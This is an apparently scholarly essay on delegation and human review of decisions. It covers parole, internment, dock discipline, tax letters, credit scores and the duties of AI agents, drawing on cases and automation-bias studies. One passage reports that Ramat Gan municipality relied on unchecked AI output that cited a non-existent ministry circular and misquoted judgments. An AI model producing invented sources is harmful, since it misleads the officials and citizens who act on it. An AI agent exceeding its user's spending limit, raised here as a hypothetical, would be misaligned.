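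Engin and colleagues might have to disagree, because a fine is coercive and a decision needs to meet only one of their four criteria. They probably have graver coercion in mind, but then their definition of the core needs to state how high the stakes must be, and it doesn't. Marsh's case changes if he overstayed because a woman had collapsed beside his car. Somebody must then judge whether that excuses him, and he should be able to explain what happened to an official who can cancel the fine.

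A bank's program then refuses him $8,000 for a van. The loss matters, but the bank is deciding what to do with its own money, and he can apply elsewhere, so he has at most a weak claim about who decides. He has a better complaint about how the bank decided if, for example, it used someone else's debts or would not explain the refusal. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) lists credit among the areas in which people should keep "final say or review". Final say and review are different demands, and review seems enough for an ordinary loan.

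His claim is stronger if every lender relies on one company's score, since he can't escape a bad judgment by going to another bank. The EU Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that the score may itself count as the decision if lenders draw strongly on it. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, would also extend protection to automated decisions with legal effects on groups. That would help people whom a score disadvantages as a group, even if each refusal looks minor.

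Next, the warehouse's software reports that Marsh packs too slowly, and his employer dismisses him. The employer has great power over Marsh because he has a prison record, and he may lose his home as well as his wages. The company is also enforcing its own workplace rules. Marsh may have been slow because he was training two new colleagues, and deciding whether to dismiss him would then take judgment. These conditions support having a human with authority in the company make the decision, and Marsh's role there suggests it should be someone responsible for his work. SB 947 would guarantee only that a human had corroborated the score. Marsh might reasonably object that his supervisor, who knew about the training, had no part in the decision.

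Finally, a child protection office proposes to take his daughter into care. All five conditions apply, most of them strongly. The state would be using force to uphold a public standard of parenting, and either wrongly removing her or wrongly leaving her at home may cause irreversible harm. Judging whether she is safe requires weighing her fear of her father's temper against the distress of losing him. The case for an authorised human decider is about as strong here as anywhere outside the criminal courts.

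The role condition is more complicated when the state seeks to remove a child, because parents ordinarily decide where their child lives and the state needs a special right to override them. A social worker who has applied for the removal should not also rule on the application, even though she may know the family better than anyone else in government. Her relationship with the family makes her a valuable witness, but a judge who has never met them should decide.

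In England, only a court can make a care order under the Children Act 1989, a rule that long predates any proposal to automate the decision. The Act also lets the police keep a child somewhere safe for up to 72 hours without a court order, because a child in immediate danger cannot wait for a hearing. Neither rule stops an office from using a program to choose which families its social workers visit. So although a court can refuse to remove Marsh's daughter, it never hears about a child whose danger the program missed and nobody else reported.

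## When a decision may be handed to someone or something else

Suppose the parole board has a backlog of 400 files and resolves that its clerk may decide the simple ones. The clerk had no permission when he released Marsh. He now has written permission, but it is valid only if the board was entitled to give it.

The board's power to decide who gets parole does not by itself give it the further power, in Hohfeld's sense, to pass that decision to the clerk. Similarly, a friend who borrows a woman's car may drive it but may not lend it to his brother. Lawyers express this in the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* (a delegate may not delegate further).

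The maxim protects a choice that somebody has already made. The woman chose her friend because she trusts his driving, and she may never have met his brother. The legislature chose a board of three members, perhaps so that they would argue about each prisoner before releasing him. If the board could let the clerk decide instead, the legislature's choice would not bind it. Locke used the same reasoning to argue that a legislature may not transfer its power to make laws, because the people delegated that power to it.

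The maxim has less force when nobody conferred the power. Nobody gave Ms B her right to refuse the ventilator, so she would not have overridden anybody's choice of decider by asking a friend to decide for her. People can therefore hand over decisions about their own lives more freely than officials can hand over public ones.

The legal scholar John Willis argued in 1943 that the maxim against delegation is at most a guide to interpreting statutes. On this view, a court has to work out whether the legislature meant the holder of a power to decide in person, and the exceptions to the maxim are cases where it did not.

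### Express permission

Some statutes expressly allow a decision-maker to hand a decision to someone else. The Local Government Act 1972 lets an English council hand most of its functions to a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council. The permission covers only those recipients. In a 1986 case about the London borough of Hillingdon, the courts held that one person is not a committee. A council therefore could not hand decisions to a committee chairman acting alone, although it could have handed the same decisions to a single officer.

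Someone who receives a delegated power usually may not delegate it further. Under Australia's Acts Interpretation Act 1901, for example, if a minister delegates a power to the head of her department, the head may use it but may not delegate it to an assistant unless another law allows it.

### When an official's act counts as the minister's

During the Second World War, a civil servant requisitioned a factory under regulations that gave the power to the Commissioners of Works. The company, Carltona Ltd, argued that a commissioner should have made the decision personally. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 1943, as the UK Supreme Court recounted in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). Lord Greene said that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one, and that officials normally use ministers' powers on their behalf. He added that constitutionally the official's decision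 is the minister's own, in a passage that *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants* reproduces.

On Lord Greene's account, the minister has not handed anything over, so the Carltona rule is not strictly an exception to the maxim. That account can look like a fiction, since the minister may never have heard of the factory. It is easier to defend if "the minister" in a statute is the usual name for a department whose head answers to Parliament for its actions. A factory owner who understands the word that way has no reason to expect the minister to consider the matter personally, and so has no complaint about who decided.

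The courts later applied the rule to much more serious decisions. In *Doody*, in the early 1990s, they allowed junior ministers to decide how long prisoners serving life sentences had to wait before the Home Secretary could consider releasing them. There had been 274 such cases in 1990.

### An internment order that needed the minister in person

In July 1973 a junior minister signed an order to detain Gerry Adams, who later led the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. Britain was then holding suspected terrorists in Northern Ireland without trial. The law allowed an interim custody order "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone was suspected of involvement in terrorism. The prisoner had to go free unless the police referred the case within 28 days to a commissioner, who could order further detention. Adams twice tried to escape, and courts sentenced him to a total of four and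 a half years for the attempts.

In 2009 Adams learned of a 1974 legal opinion that the government had since released. It warned that the Secretary of State probably needed to consider each case himself. Both sides accepted that William Whitelaw, who held the office in 1973, had not considered Adams's case. The UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the order was invalid. It quashed the convictions because Adams had not been in lawful custody when he tried to escape.

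Lord Kerr relied mainly on the wording of the law. One paragraph gave the Secretary of State the power to make an order, and a separate paragraph allowed him or a junior minister to sign "an interim custody order of the Secretary of State". If junior ministers could also make orders, there was no obvious reason to separate making from signing. Kerr also thought Parliament would have wanted the Secretary of State to decide something as serious as detention without trial, possibly without limit of time. The work was manageable, since Merlyn Rees, who became Secretary of State in March 1974, considered every order personally.

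A minister who answered to Parliament could not intern Adams, even though a civil servant could requisition the factory in *Carltona*, so the result did not depend on rank. Kerr also doubted that courts should presume that the *Carltona* rule applies unless a statute excludes it. He provisionally thought they should look at the statute's structure and language and at how serious the consequences are.

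Parliament responded with the *Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023*, which treats junior ministers as having always had the power to make these orders. It also bars former detainees from suing, or receiving compensation for a quashed conviction, on the ground that a junior minister made the order. The High Court ruled these sections incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. According to The Irish Times' *New UK legislation moves to block payouts to Gerry Adams* (2025), the Labour government did not appeal against that part of the ruling but kept the sections until its Northern Ireland Troubles Bill could replace them. The Bill is still before Parliament, as The Irish Times' *Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment* (2026) reports.

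Hilary Benn, the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, defended the replacement clauses in a written statement, *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (Benn, 2025). He argued that the grounds for detaining Adams were sound, so the decision "would have been precisely the same" if Whitelaw had made it. Even if that is true, it does not answer the complaint that the wrong person decided. Benn also described the order as unlawful because Whitelaw had not signed it. The defect was actually that Whitelaw had not made the decision, since the law had always let junior ministers sign.

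The government has a better argument from Parliament's authority. In his preface to Policy Exchange's *Misjudging Parliament's reversal of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams*, Lord Hope, a former deputy president of the Supreme Court, called Parliament's power to reverse such rulings a pillar of the constitution. If Parliament decides who holds a power, it can presumably also correct a court that has misread its choice. But if the court read the 1972 law correctly, a later statute can change only the order's legal effect, not whether Whitelaw considered detaining Adams.

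### A board that passed on its power to punish

The parole board's written permission to the clerk closely resembles the arrangement in the Court of Appeal's *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953). In April 1950, fourteen London lightermen, who carried cargo on barges, refused orders to load sugar outside their customary hours. The port manager suspended each for a week without pay. Wartime law had given him that power, but a 1947 scheme had moved it to a local board with equal numbers of workers' and employers' representatives. The board had resolved to let him carry on much as before, except that nobody could dismiss a man summarily without its permission.

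The men learned of the board's resolutions only after they sued. By the end of the case they accepted that the orders to load had been lawful, so the board might well have suspended them too. The Court of Appeal still declared the suspensions unlawful. Lord Justice Denning reasoned that the board acted as a judge between workers and employers, and that a body with a judicial function may delegate it only if the law allows this expressly or by necessary implication.

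Nobody questioned the manager's good faith, but the hand-over mattered because both sides had an equal voice on the board, and one official could not reproduce that. A union representative on the board made this point in 1947, when he proposed that pairs of members hear the cases instead. The scheme also expressly let the board delegate work on its registers to a committee, which suggests that its drafters would have said so if they had wanted the board to delegate discipline too.

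The trial judge thought the board could not deal with some 2,000 men's cases a year. Lord Justice Singleton replied that too much work was no excuse. Denning suggested setting the quorum at two, so that one member from each side could sit as the board, probably one day a week. That would mean about 38 men per sitting, or less than 13 minutes each in an eight-hour day, though a pair could hear all the men from one dispute together.

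A heavy workload is evidence of what the person who conferred a power expected, but it does not itself permit the holder to pass the power on. The volume of work helped the minister in *Carltona* because whoever gives a minister thousands of requisitions must expect officials to handle them. It did not help the dock board because the dock scheme had just taken discipline away from an official.

The board also could not make the suspensions valid by approving them afterwards. Denning pointed out that later approval has the same effect as an instruction given beforehand, and the board had no power to give that instruction. Similarly, the parole board cannot validate the clerk's ruling on Marsh by recording its approval at the next meeting. It would have to consider and decide Marsh's application itself.

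### Letting someone else's policy decide

A decider can also give a decision away without passing a resolution, and perhaps without noticing. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig for gravel on good farmland and appealed to the housing minister after the local authority refused permission. The housing minister, whose policy was to refuse such requests if the Minister of Agriculture objected, dismissed the appeal because he did object. Mr Justice Willis quashed the decision because the Minister of Agriculture, who had no power to decide planning appeals, had in practice made it.

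The housing minister was free to consult his colleague and to give his colleague's views great weight. He went wrong because nothing the company said could have succeeded while the objection stood. This suggests that a decision-maker has handed over the decision, and not just taken advice, if nothing could have persuaded them to depart from the adviser's answer, since that gives the adviser a veto.

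The test needs a qualification, because in *Audit Commission v Ealing* (2005) the Court of Appeal allowed a national auditor to build another inspectorate's ratings into its own assessments of councils, even though a bad rating could determine the result. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the two cases is that the auditor's job was to design a method of assessment, and it chose one that used the ratings, whereas the housing minister had to judge an individual appeal. A decision-maker can make another person's findings decisive if it has the power to make a rule, but not if it owes each applicant an individual judgment.

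### Handing over the work but keeping the liability

The law of negligence also uses the phrase "non-delegable duties", but with a different meaning. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson organised by an independent contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the council's duty to her was non-delegable, so the council would be liable if the people running the lesson had been careless, however carefully it had chosen the contractor. The court emphasised that the girl was in the school's care and had no control over whom it used to teach her.

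The council was allowed to hire someone else to give the lesson, but it remained liable for the teaching. If the lesson had gone well, the council would have fulfilled its duty completely. The dock board, by contrast, would have breached its duty even if the port manager had judged every case perfectly.

Answering for a decision and making it are separate duties, and an agent can satisfy one without the other. The chairman of the dock board argued in 1947 that officers could handle discipline because they would be responsible to the board. Whitelaw was likewise responsible to Parliament for what his junior ministers did. That responsibility did not make the decision valid in either case. If a software company offers to pay for every mistake its program makes, it takes on liability, but this does not affect whether a public body may let the program decide.

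### Whether a program is like an official, a contractor or a rule

Unless a statute provides for it, it is doubtful whether the Carltona rule, under which a civil servant's decisions count as the minister's, covers a computer program. After *Adams*, the doubt should grow with the seriousness of the decision. A program is like a civil servant in that a minister can answer to Parliament for it and can order her staff to turn it off. But it has not taken on an office, and nobody can discipline it for misusing one. When the British Parliament automated benefits, it legislated instead of relying on this comparison. The Social Security Act 1998 expressly allows a computer to make decisions for the Secretary of State if an official is responsible for its operation.

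If a program is more like a contractor, the department needs separate permission to use it, because a contractor's staff do not belong to the department. The Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994 lets ministers authorise outsiders, by formal order, to do many tasks that officials could do on their behalf. With some exceptions, the Act excludes the functions of courts and tasks that necessarily affect someone's liberty. The supplier is more like a contractor than the program is, because the supplier's employees make choices that the department might have made differently.

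If a program only applies a rule written by the person or body entitled to decide, as with the parole board's published rule, that person or body does not seem to have handed over the decision. Any objection to the board's use of a fixed rule would apply equally if a person applied the rule instead.

None of these comparisons fits a machine learning model completely. Officials might set the threshold while a supplier chooses the data and trains the model, so it would be misleading to say that either one alone decides. It is more useful to list the choices that affect the outcome and find out who made each one.

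Suppose a model gives prisoners a score from 0 to 100, and the board releases everyone who scores below 30. The board chose 30 because about 12 in 100 past prisoners with that score committed another offence within two years, and it considers any risk below that acceptable. The supplier then updates the model. A score of 30 now corresponds to a risk of 8 in 100, and Marsh's score rises from 27 to 34, which corresponds to a risk of 9 in 100. Marsh stays in prison although his estimated risk is below the board's limit of 12 in 100. The supplier has in effect made the board's rule stricter, perhaps without intending to.

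The board could have avoided this by setting its threshold at a 12 per cent risk instead of a score. The update would then have changed only the estimate of Marsh's risk, and supplying an estimate only helps the board decide. But the percentage depends on whether the supplier counts arrests or convictions as further offences. If 12 in 100 prisoners are arrested again and only 7 in 100 are convicted, that choice greatly affects who goes free. It requires a judgment about which risks justify keeping someone in prison, so the board should make it, though the supplier can reasonably decide technical matters such as how to store the files.

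### What a person may leave to an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for its user, such as making purchases, without asking about every step. Suppose Ruth tells one to buy diesel for her farm and spend no more than $5,000. In the law of agency, which deals with people who act for others, the person who gives the authority is the principal, and the agent can make contracts that bind the principal.

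An AI agent may not be an agent in this legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On this view, the order for diesel is Ruth's, as it would be if she had sent it by letter. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, also allows two programs to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms.

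If a human agent exceeds Ruth's spending limit and spends $9,000, she can often refuse to pay, unless she led the seller to think the agent had authority to spend that much or she approves the purchase later. If a program does the same and the law treats it as her instrument, it is less clear that she can say the order was not hers. She would be wise to set the limit in the payment system as well as in her instructions.

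People may leave a decision like buying diesel to almost anyone, but other acts are more personal. The Wills Act 1837 lets someone else sign an English will in the testator's presence and at her direction, but it does not let that person decide for her. The internment orders involved the same distinction between signing and deciding. English law also allows adults to appoint an attorney to make medical decisions if they lose capacity, but the attorney must be an individual. Ms B could therefore have appointed a friend but not a program. While she had capacity, though, she could have asked a program for advice and adopted its answer.

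The attorney has less freedom to hand over a decision than the patient who appointed him. She chose him, perhaps because he knows her, so he may consult a program that predicts her wishes but may not promise to do whatever it recommends. Similarly, a parole board member may not have an AI agent attend meetings and vote for her, even if it would always vote as she would, because the legislature gave the vote to her.

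The problem of sub-delegation also arises when AI agents pass tasks to other programs. Under section 190 of the Indian Contract Act 1872, an agent who has undertaken to do something personally may not employ a sub-agent to do it, unless the custom of the trade allows it or the nature of the work requires it. The rule is a sensible guide for software too, even where the law does not count a program as an agent. Ruth's program needs a payment service to buy diesel, so she has implicitly agreed to its using one, but not to letting another company's program choose the supplier.

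### Questions to ask about a hand-over

Anyone who wants to hand over a decision, or has to judge whether someone else did so properly, can work through these questions in order.

1. Does the recipient get the decision or only provide assistance? If the entitled decider could still be persuaded to depart from the recipient's answer, it is probably assistance, and the remaining questions do not arise.
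2. Where did the power come from? People may usually hand over decisions about their own affairs, unless the law requires them to act in person. Someone who received the power from others needs their permission.
3. Does a statute, contract or other instrument permit this hand-over? If it does, check that it covers this recipient, and do not assume that the recipient may pass the decision on again.
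4. If nothing gives express permission, why did this holder get the power? A department probably got it on the understanding that officials would do the work. A balanced board, or a minister whose personal judgment the law requires, should keep it. The more serious the decision, the clearer the permission should be.
5. If the recipient is a program, who made the choices that required judgment? The entitled decider should make any that the supplier made without permission, and should look at them again whenever the program changes.

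## How to tell whether the entitled person made the decision

The board's chair may have signed the letter refusing Marsh parole without ever opening his file. Approving a decision that someone or something else has made is called rubber-stamping. A rubber-stamped decision has the right signature and may well be correct, so neither the signature nor the result shows whether the person who signed it made the decision.

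### The one who decides must hear

An American statute let the Secretary of Agriculture cap the rates that livestock agencies charged, but only after a "full hearing". In June 1933 he signed an order for the Kansas City stockyards, in which he said he had carefully considered the entire record. The agencies alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or argument, and knew only what his staff had told him in private. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that the agencies were entitled to prove this and, if they did, to have the order set aside. "The one who decides must hear," Chief Justice Hughes wrote. The Secretary's own statement that he had considered the record could not settle the matter, because otherwise he could satisfy the statute just by saying so.

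Hughes distinguished this from ordinary delegation. If the Assistant Secretary had heard the argument and then made the order himself, the only question would have been whether he could be given the power. Instead, the Assistant Secretary heard the argument, but the Secretary alone took responsibility for the order without having heard it.

The Secretary had to consider and appraise the evidence himself, but he did not have to be present for the testimony. An examiner could take the evidence, competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, and the agencies could argue in writing. The court did not say how short a summary may be before the official who reads it is trusting its author instead of appraising the evidence.

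When the case returned, the Secretary testified that he had dipped into the bulky record to get its drift and had read the agencies' briefs. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court held the order void for lack of a full hearing, because the agencies had no fair chance to learn what the government proposed and respond to it. The Court also said that judges should not probe the Secretary's mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required. Lawyers later questioned the Secretary at length about how he reached another order, and in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) the Court went further, saying that he should never have had to answer such questions, any more than a judge should. In 1971 the Court allowed exceptions, for example where there is strong evidence of bad faith.

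American officials have a duty to consider the evidence themselves, but the people affected can rarely question them about whether they did. This restriction is sensible, since officials would otherwise spend much of their time in court explaining old decisions, but it also protects officials who signed without reading. Presuming that an official did her job is reasonable when she handles a few large cases a year, but much less so when a program sends her hundreds of recommendations a week.

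### A letter that its sender had not read

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. An officer named Celantano discussed the debt with him and then entered some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Celantano did not read it before it went out. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later said it had not waived the remaining $318,000 or so.

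Two of the three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) sided with the tax office. They thought Pintarich had read the letter naturally, but held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Celantano had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. He also believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to waive so much. Nobody had concluded that the office should waive the interest, so there was no decision. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

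Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether Celantano's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see the letter as a decision. Celantano was doing his job and had the authority to do it. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter and signs it without checking for mistakes, when it contains one. In his view, an authority should not be able to disown such a letter by pointing to what its officer privately meant. He added that computers increasingly make decisions without human mental input, and that the law's idea of a decision has to take account of this. For the same reason, he doubted the majority's view that the situation was unlikely to arise often.

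The judges disagreed about whether the letter bound the tax office, which is a separate question from whether an entitled official had decided. One could hold the office to the letter because Pintarich reasonably relied on it, and still accept that no official had decided to waive the interest. The majority's test is better at showing whether anyone decided. As a test of whether a letter binds the authority, it favours the authority, which can ask its own officer what he was thinking. Someone whose application was refused without any official considering it could use the same reasoning to argue that it is still undecided, but he would first have to find out that no official had considered it.

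### A score that settles the answer

A bank official who reads a file, understands it and signs the refusal herself may still not have made the decision. A lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

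The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to the woman, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally do not know how the scores work.

Verfassungsblog (2023) found it less clear that a score is a decision, and noted that the Court relied on the German court's account of how lenders use scores. That account does not establish whether a loan officer who refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores is making the decisions herself. She might have studied each applicant's income and debts and found that 98 could not afford the loan, or she might never look past the score and have let two through by accident. The Court did not need to separate these cases, because it was interpreting a rule that protects people from the effects of automated scoring. To find out whether the officer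 decides, one would have to give her a misleading score, such as a low score for an applicant who has a large, steady income and no debts but whom the agency has confused with someone else. If she would refuse him too, the score determines her decisions.

### A circular that did not exist

Nevo Ben Cohen is a special education pupil in Ramat Gan, Israel. His parents are separated, and he spends eight days of every fourteen with his mother and six with his father. His father asked the municipality to provide transport to school from his home as well. The municipality refused in May 2025, quoting three sections of a Ministry of Education circular. The father's lawyer could not find the circular, and the ministry replied that it knew of no such document. The municipality also attributed statements to court judgments that did not contain them.

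The father went to court, and the parties agreed that the boy would get transport from his father's address whenever he did not need it from his mother's. Only the legal costs were still in dispute when the Israeli Supreme Court decided *Nevo Ben Cohen v. Ramat Gan Municipality* (2026). The municipality argued that any misquotation was a technical error and that the legal basis was still sound. The judges had no doubt that the municipality had used AI without checking the output, partly because its court papers contained further false citations even after the court had asked it about AI. They ordered it to pay 30,000 shekels in costs.

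Vice President Noam Sohlberg of the Israeli Supreme Court, who wrote the lead opinion, classified the fault as arbitrariness, which in Israeli law means acting without attention to the relevant facts and reasons. He wrote that officials may use AI to help formulate and draft a decision, but they must examine and verify both the judgment and the reasoning behind it. The court expressly left open whether authorities could do without human involvement if AI systems became more reliable than professionals.

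Justice Gila Kanfi-Steinitz of the Israeli Supreme Court agreed with Sohlberg but thought the problem might sometimes go to the root of an authority's power, because an authority may not give up its discretion or delegate it without express permission. In her concurrence, she said that using AI as a calculator, database or drafting tool is assistance, but that moving the centre of gravity of the judgment from a person to the tool may amount to forbidden delegation, both to the algorithm and, implicitly, to the private companies that develop it. The court did not decide the case on this ground, since she said only that this may happen in some cases and the third judge simply agreed with Sohlberg.

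Arbitrariness concerns how a decision was made, whereas forbidden delegation concerns who made it. If the circular had been real and the tool had quoted it accurately, but no official had read the letter before it went out, Sohlberg's worry about unreliable systems would be much weaker. The objection to delegation would still apply. The two opinions are closer than their labels suggest, though, because Sohlberg also said that an official who relies blindly on AI has in essence exercised no discretion, which is close to saying that nobody entitled to decide had decided.

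The letter alone cannot show which fault occurred, because the father would have received the same pages either way. An official might have considered his request, concluded that the boy's registered address settled it, and asked the tool to write up the reasons. In that case the right person decided and then gave false reasons. Or the official might have pasted the lawyer's letter into the tool and sent whatever came back, in which case the right person never made the decision.

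Kanfi-Steinitz thought it indisputable that a human decider would have produced a completely different outcome. That seems too confident, because the municipality had already refused the same request in September 2023, on the ground that the separation agreement gave custody to the mother. Her point about delegation does not depend on this claim. If no official considered the father's request in 2025, he can complain about that even if every official would have refused it.

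### What an official needs in order to decide

Kanfi-Steinitz warned that having a human being present is not enough. Depending on the decision and the system, she would ask that the person know the system's strengths and limits well and, more importantly, have the competence and authority to reject its recommendations. Her remarks, together with *Morgan* and *Pintarich*, suggest five things to look for. Suppose a program recommends refusing Marsh parole, and a board member named Reyes has to decide.

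Reyes needs access to the evidence. Staff may summarise the file for her, as the Secretary's staff could, but the summary has to include any evidence against the recommendation, such as Marsh's six years without a disciplinary report. If the program that makes the recommendation also writes the summary, she can check the recommendation only against the program's own account of the evidence.

She needs enough time to use that evidence. If her computer shows that she had an 80-page file open for only 40 seconds before refusing Marsh, she did not read it. A longer time proves less, since she may have left it open while she made coffee.

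Competence includes knowing the tool as well as the subject. Celantano presumably understood tax debts, but he did not know what the template would print. Reyes may be an excellent judge of prisoners and still make a mistake if nobody has told her that the program ignores everything in a file after the last annual review.

She also needs to be able to depart from the recommendation in practice. If agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing takes a three-page form and counts against her at her annual appraisal, she has little freedom to disagree even though the rules permit it. She also has to know that she has this power. Celantano could have waived Pintarich's interest, but he could hardly decide whether to do so while he believed that only someone senior to him was allowed to.

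Finally, Reyes should have reasons of her own. They can be the same as the program's if she understands and believes them, just as a judge may accept one side's argument. A good way to check is to ask her what in the file would have changed her mind. She should be able to name something, such as a firmer offer of work, if she weighed the file, but she can do little more than repeat the score if she only signed. Similarly, an official in Ramat Gan who wanted to base a refusal on the circular would probably have tried to open it.

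Reyes could not have decided Marsh's case properly if she lacked the evidence, the competence or the power to disagree, however long she spent on it. Having all three shows only that she could have decided it. Her record over many cases helps to show whether she usually decides the cases given to her.

### Counting reversals

Managers often measure human review by how often the reviewer overturns the program. Suppose the program makes 1,000 recommendations to release or refuse, and 50 are wrong. Three reviewers each go through all 1,000.

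| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overturned, of 50 | Right recommendations overturned, of 950 | Overall reversal rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 40 (80%) | 10 (1%) | 5% | 20 |
| Bell | 3 (6%) | 47 (5%) | 5% | 94 |
| Cole | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50 |

Ames and Bell overturn recommendations at the same overall rate. Ames is 76 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one, so she is clearly responding to what is in the files. Bell overturns right and wrong recommendations about equally often, as she would if she picked files at random. Her reversals nearly double the number of errors, so the prisoners would have been better off with Cole, who signs every recommendation.

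A low overall rate of overturning proves nothing by itself, because it depends on the program's error rate as well as on the reviewer. The program here makes 50 errors in 1,000 files, so a reviewer who caught them all and made none of her own would overturn only 5 per cent. If engineers reduced the program's errors to 5 in 1,000, the same reviewer would overturn 0.5 per cent. A reviewer of the original program who caught only 5 of its 50 errors and changed nothing else would have that same rate, but she would have let 45 errors through. A high rate doesn't prove independent judgment either, since Bell could reach one by overturning 300 files at random.

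To compare the two rates, the board has to know which recommendations were wrong. Checking a random sample of 100 would turn up only about five errors. Waiting to see who reoffends does not help with the prisoners the board keeps in prison, because nobody learns what they would have done outside. The board could instead plant mistakes, for example by putting another prisoner's disciplinary reports into ten files, and take the files back before any order takes effect. A reviewer who normally notices half of such mistakes would miss all ten about once in a thousand times.

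Planted mistakes test whether a reviewer reads the file. They cannot test her view of how much risk is acceptable, because there is no agreed answer to compare it with. A reviewer can also read carefully and still agree with a bad recommendation. Cole's record makes it very likely that he is not deciding anything, but it is possible that he considered all 1,000 files and has terrible judgment.

### What experiments have found

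Kanfi-Steinitz drew on Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He thought the policies could even do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable. Kanfi-Steinitz also mentioned that researchers have described both automation bias, where people rely too heavily on a system's output, and algorithm aversion, where they reject it without good reason.

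*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, has since shown how strong automation bias can be. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong in the main set of 40 X-rays. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were correct 82.3 and 45.5 per cent of the time, respectively.

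The least experienced group corrected about 20 per cent of the wrong suggestions and departed from about 20 per cent of the right ones, which looks a lot like Bell. The likeness is inexact because the scale has several categories, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion without finding the right one. The most experienced group did much better, correcting 46 per cent of the wrong suggestions and departing from 18 per cent of the right ones. Competence seems to help a good deal but not to be enough, since even this group failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions.

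*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a larger experiment on whether human review prevents discrimination. The participants were 1,400 professionals in hiring and banking in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow a program that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their review did not prevent the discrimination.

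People may not defer to machines more than to other people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This is somewhat reassuring about algorithms, but it also suggests that officials who rely on their staff, as the Secretary of Agriculture allegedly did, need as much scrutiny as those who rely on algorithms.

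Reviewers do sometimes catch errors in practice. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied an American child-protection hotline where a technical fault had caused the risk tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had other information about the families, which probably helps explain why they did better than we would expect from Green's argument.

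### Proof in a single case

Marsh wants to know whether Reyes considered his file, but her record with other prisoners can only make this more or less likely. He cannot count on an admission. Gerry Adams won partly because both sides accepted that the Secretary of State had never considered his case, and the tax office won because Celantano testified that he had made no decision on the interest. Marsh probably won't be able to question Reyes if his courts follow the American rule.

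Marsh may not even know that the board used a program. Sohlberg thought it made sense to require authorities to disclose their use of AI, at least where it may greatly affect people. law.co.il's *Israeli Supreme Court Imposes Duties on Organizations Using AI* (2026) lists transparency among the new duties that the judgment imposed, but Sohlberg said that Israeli law did not yet contain such a requirement and offered his remarks only as reflections. Disclosure would at least let Marsh know to ask about the program.

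A record made at the time would help him more. The board could have Reyes write down a provisional view and a sentence of reasons before she sees the program's recommendation, and then log her final decision. Suppose she and the program initially disagree about 60 prisoners in a year, and she adopts its answer every time. Unless she can point to something in each file that she had overlooked, the program is deciding those cases. She might reply that she would be foolish not to follow a program that is usually right when they disagree.

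## When another decider would get it right more often

If the program is right more often than Reyes, and she follows her own judgment whenever they disagree, more prisoners get the wrong result. Whether she should accept the extra mistakes depends on how strong the duty about who decides is and what kinds of reasons can outweigh it.

### Duties that accuracy cannot outweigh

An absolute duty holds whatever the consequences of keeping it. A pro tanto duty has weight but gives way to strong enough opposing reasons. Brink (2024), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, calls the matching view of rights "contributory", because a right contributes one reason that someone still has to weigh against others. Very few duties are plausibly absolute. Alan Gewirth proposed that everyone has an absolute right not to be the victim of a homicidal project, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that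 some people would infringe even that right to prevent a great many deaths.

A duty can also be absolute against one kind of reason and pro tanto against another. Ms B's right to refuse the ventilator did not give way to her doctors' better judgment, but a serious danger to other people might have justified overriding her. Warren Quinn, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought a person should have the primary say over her own body and mind because denying her that say would be "a grave indignity", not because the arrangement promotes welfare. If Ms B's right never depended on her choosing well, it does not weaken when someone else would choose better.

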